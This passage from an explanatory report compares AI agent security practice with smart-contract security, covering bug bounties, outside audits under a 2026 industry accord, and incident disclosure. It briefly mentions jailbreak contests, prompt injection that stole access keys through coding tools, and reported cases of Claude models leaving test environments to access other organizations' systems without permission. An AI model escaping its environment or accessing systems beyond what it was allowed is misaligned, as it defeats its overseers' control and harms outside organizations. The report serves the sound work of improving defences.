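| Anthropic | Flaws in code and infrastructure | Jailbreaks, harmful content, false answers | No full table; $100 for some lesser reports |
| Google | Changes to a victim's account, leaked data, stolen model data | Jailbreaks, prompt injection as such, alignment problems | Up to $20,000 |

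OpenAI's 50% rule saves its staff from chasing attacks that worked once by luck, but it also excludes some dangerous ones. An attack that works 1% of the time falls far short of the threshold, yet if it took $100 from each victim, an attacker who tried it on 100,000 agents would make about $100,000.

Anthropic pays only one bounty for several flaws with the same cause. This makes sense for code, where one fix can remove them all. But a company could argue that all prompt injection attacks have the same cause, the model's failure to separate instructions from data, which nobody knows how to fix.

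Bounties can still work for a model if the company can define failure narrowly. In an earlier programme, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many questions. Participants attacked one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, trying to get past a safeguard meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Failure is much harder to define in advance for a general assistant.

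### Why agent bounties pay less

Google's maximum bounty for an AI flaw is $20,000, the same as the median award for a critical contract flaw on Immunefi, while Wormhole offers up to $1 million. Google had paid just over $430,000 in total for AI flaws by October 2025, compared with the $107.3 million that Immunefi's programmes paid for critical flaws in about five years.

Google has the money to offer higher rewards for bugs in its AI products. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) reports that Google paid a record $17.1 million in bounties in 2025. The company now offers up to $1.5 million for a bug in Android, its phone software, which is 75 times its maximum for AI products.

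The finder's alternatives to reporting the flaw probably matter more. Someone who can empty a contract may be choosing between collecting a bounty and stealing millions of dollars. An attack on an agent often yields information instead of money, and the attacker may have to reach each victim separately.

Attacks on models are also plentiful. In the 2025 public contest, participants produced more than 62,000 successful attacks in a month for $171,800 in prizes, or less than $3 each. Paying $7,500 for each would have cost $465 million, and the models would still have been vulnerable to attacks with new wording. Many of the attacks were presumably similar, so a real programme would reject most as duplicates.

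These reasons become less convincing once agents control large sums. A company whose agents hold customers' money faces the same problem as a DeFi protocol, because someone who finds a flaw may be able to steal more than a $7,500 reward.

Higher rewards would also attract more bad reports. Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Reports of attacks on models would make such a backlog worse, because staff have to run each attack many times.

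### What outside auditors examine

Some certificates cover the company instead of the agent. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organization manages AI, including how it assigns responsibility and assesses risks. A certified company could still release an agent that follows instructions in a stranger's email.

Outside researchers tested models with simulated tools in the 2025 contest and examined a deployed product in the EchoLeak research. An audit of a deployed agent needs both kinds of test, because the harm depends on what an attacker can get the model to request and what the harness will carry out.

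Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story of 4 December in The Jerusalem Post. The deadline implements an accord that the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

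The accord covers some deployed agents. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its text, which requires companies to monitor their models "during training and deployment" and ensure that they don't hack or access systems in unintended ways. The outside auditor assesses whether these controls work. The assessment should include agents the six companies run themselves, such as Codex and Claude Code.

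But a bank that builds its own agent on one of these models hasn't signed the accord, and the accord doesn't require anyone to audit the bank's tools, permissions or approval rules. Even at the six companies, an auditor could reasonably treat an agent that pays a false invoice as out of scope, because the agent hasn't hacked anything.

The order of the deadlines is also odd, because the companies must hire auditors by the end of December but have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their controls in place. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Hiring them early could let them improve the standards, but the standards are internal, so a company could pass by setting easy ones.

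### Is a passed audit still valid the next day?

Repeated adversarial testing can find real problems before criminals do, as apparently happened with EchoLeak. It can also show that one version of an agent resists attacks better than another, even if neither is safe.

Critics could object that customers will read "audited" as "safe", even though the supplier may replace the model soon after the audit. Smart contracts such as Balancer's have had this problem too, but it can arise much more often with agents.

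Suppose a company changes its agent every week, and each change has a 2% chance of introducing a serious flaw. Over a year, there is a 65% chance that at least one change introduces such a flaw, so an annual audit would give little assurance for most of the year. If the company tested every change and caught 80% of these flaws before release, the chance of releasing at least one would fall to 19%.

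Developers can run automated tests after every change, and these tests are good at finding old mistakes that have come back. Replaying an old attack would probably have shown Bankr's developers that their block on Grok's replies was missing.

But a company that only replays old attacks may greatly overestimate its agent's resistance, as the retests by Nasr and colleagues showed. It also needs skilled people to attack the agent regularly, especially after the supplier replaces the model.

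The critics are right about a certificate that only declares an agent secure. An audit report is much more useful if it states how many attempts the auditors made and which model version, instructions, tools and permissions they tested. The results about the model should expire when any part of that setup changes. Findings about the harness can stay valid longer. If the harness blocks every payment above $1,000, replacing the model doesn't weaken that limit, although changing the harness might.

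### Incident reports and the public record

Transactions on a public blockchain stay visible after a theft, so Daian could reconstruct The DAO theft within days without the fund's cooperation. An agent's records are usually on a company's servers, so outsiders learn about a failure only if the company, a victim or a researcher reports it.

Companies do disclose some incidents. Mascellino links the accord's wording about hacking to a series of disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, including four cases in which Claude models left test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without permission. Other flaws have received less publicity. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan used prompt injection to steal access keys through coding tools from all three companies named in the title. Anthropic paid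 $100, Microsoft's GitHub paid $500, and Google paid an undisclosed amount. None published a warning or an entry in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software flaws, so users of older versions had no notice of the danger.

A catalogue like this works well for flaws in a harness, because an entry can name the affected versions and the version that fixes them. It works less well for flaws in a model, because there may be no fixed version to recommend, and publishing the text of an attack that still works would help attackers.

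A blockchain's complete record of payments can leave out the cause of a theft, such as the missing post in the Grok case or the deception at Drift. To explain an agent's failure, investigators need a record of what the agent read, which tools it called and which version was running.

Most of that can't be public by default, because it may include a user's email or medical records. Companies could publish a summary of each incident with the private details removed, and let an outside auditor check it against the full records. The accord doesn't provide for this. Its auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and none of its four layers of oversight involves publishing findings.

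A shared record also needs to include how much people used each agent. Ten incidents in 10,000 tasks would be alarming, while ten in 10 million might be a good result. A company that reports every failure will also look worse than one that hides most of them. Researchers could compare audited and unaudited smart contract protocols because they could count those that had not been robbed. To make a similar comparison for agents, they would need companies to publish the number of tasks as well as the failures.
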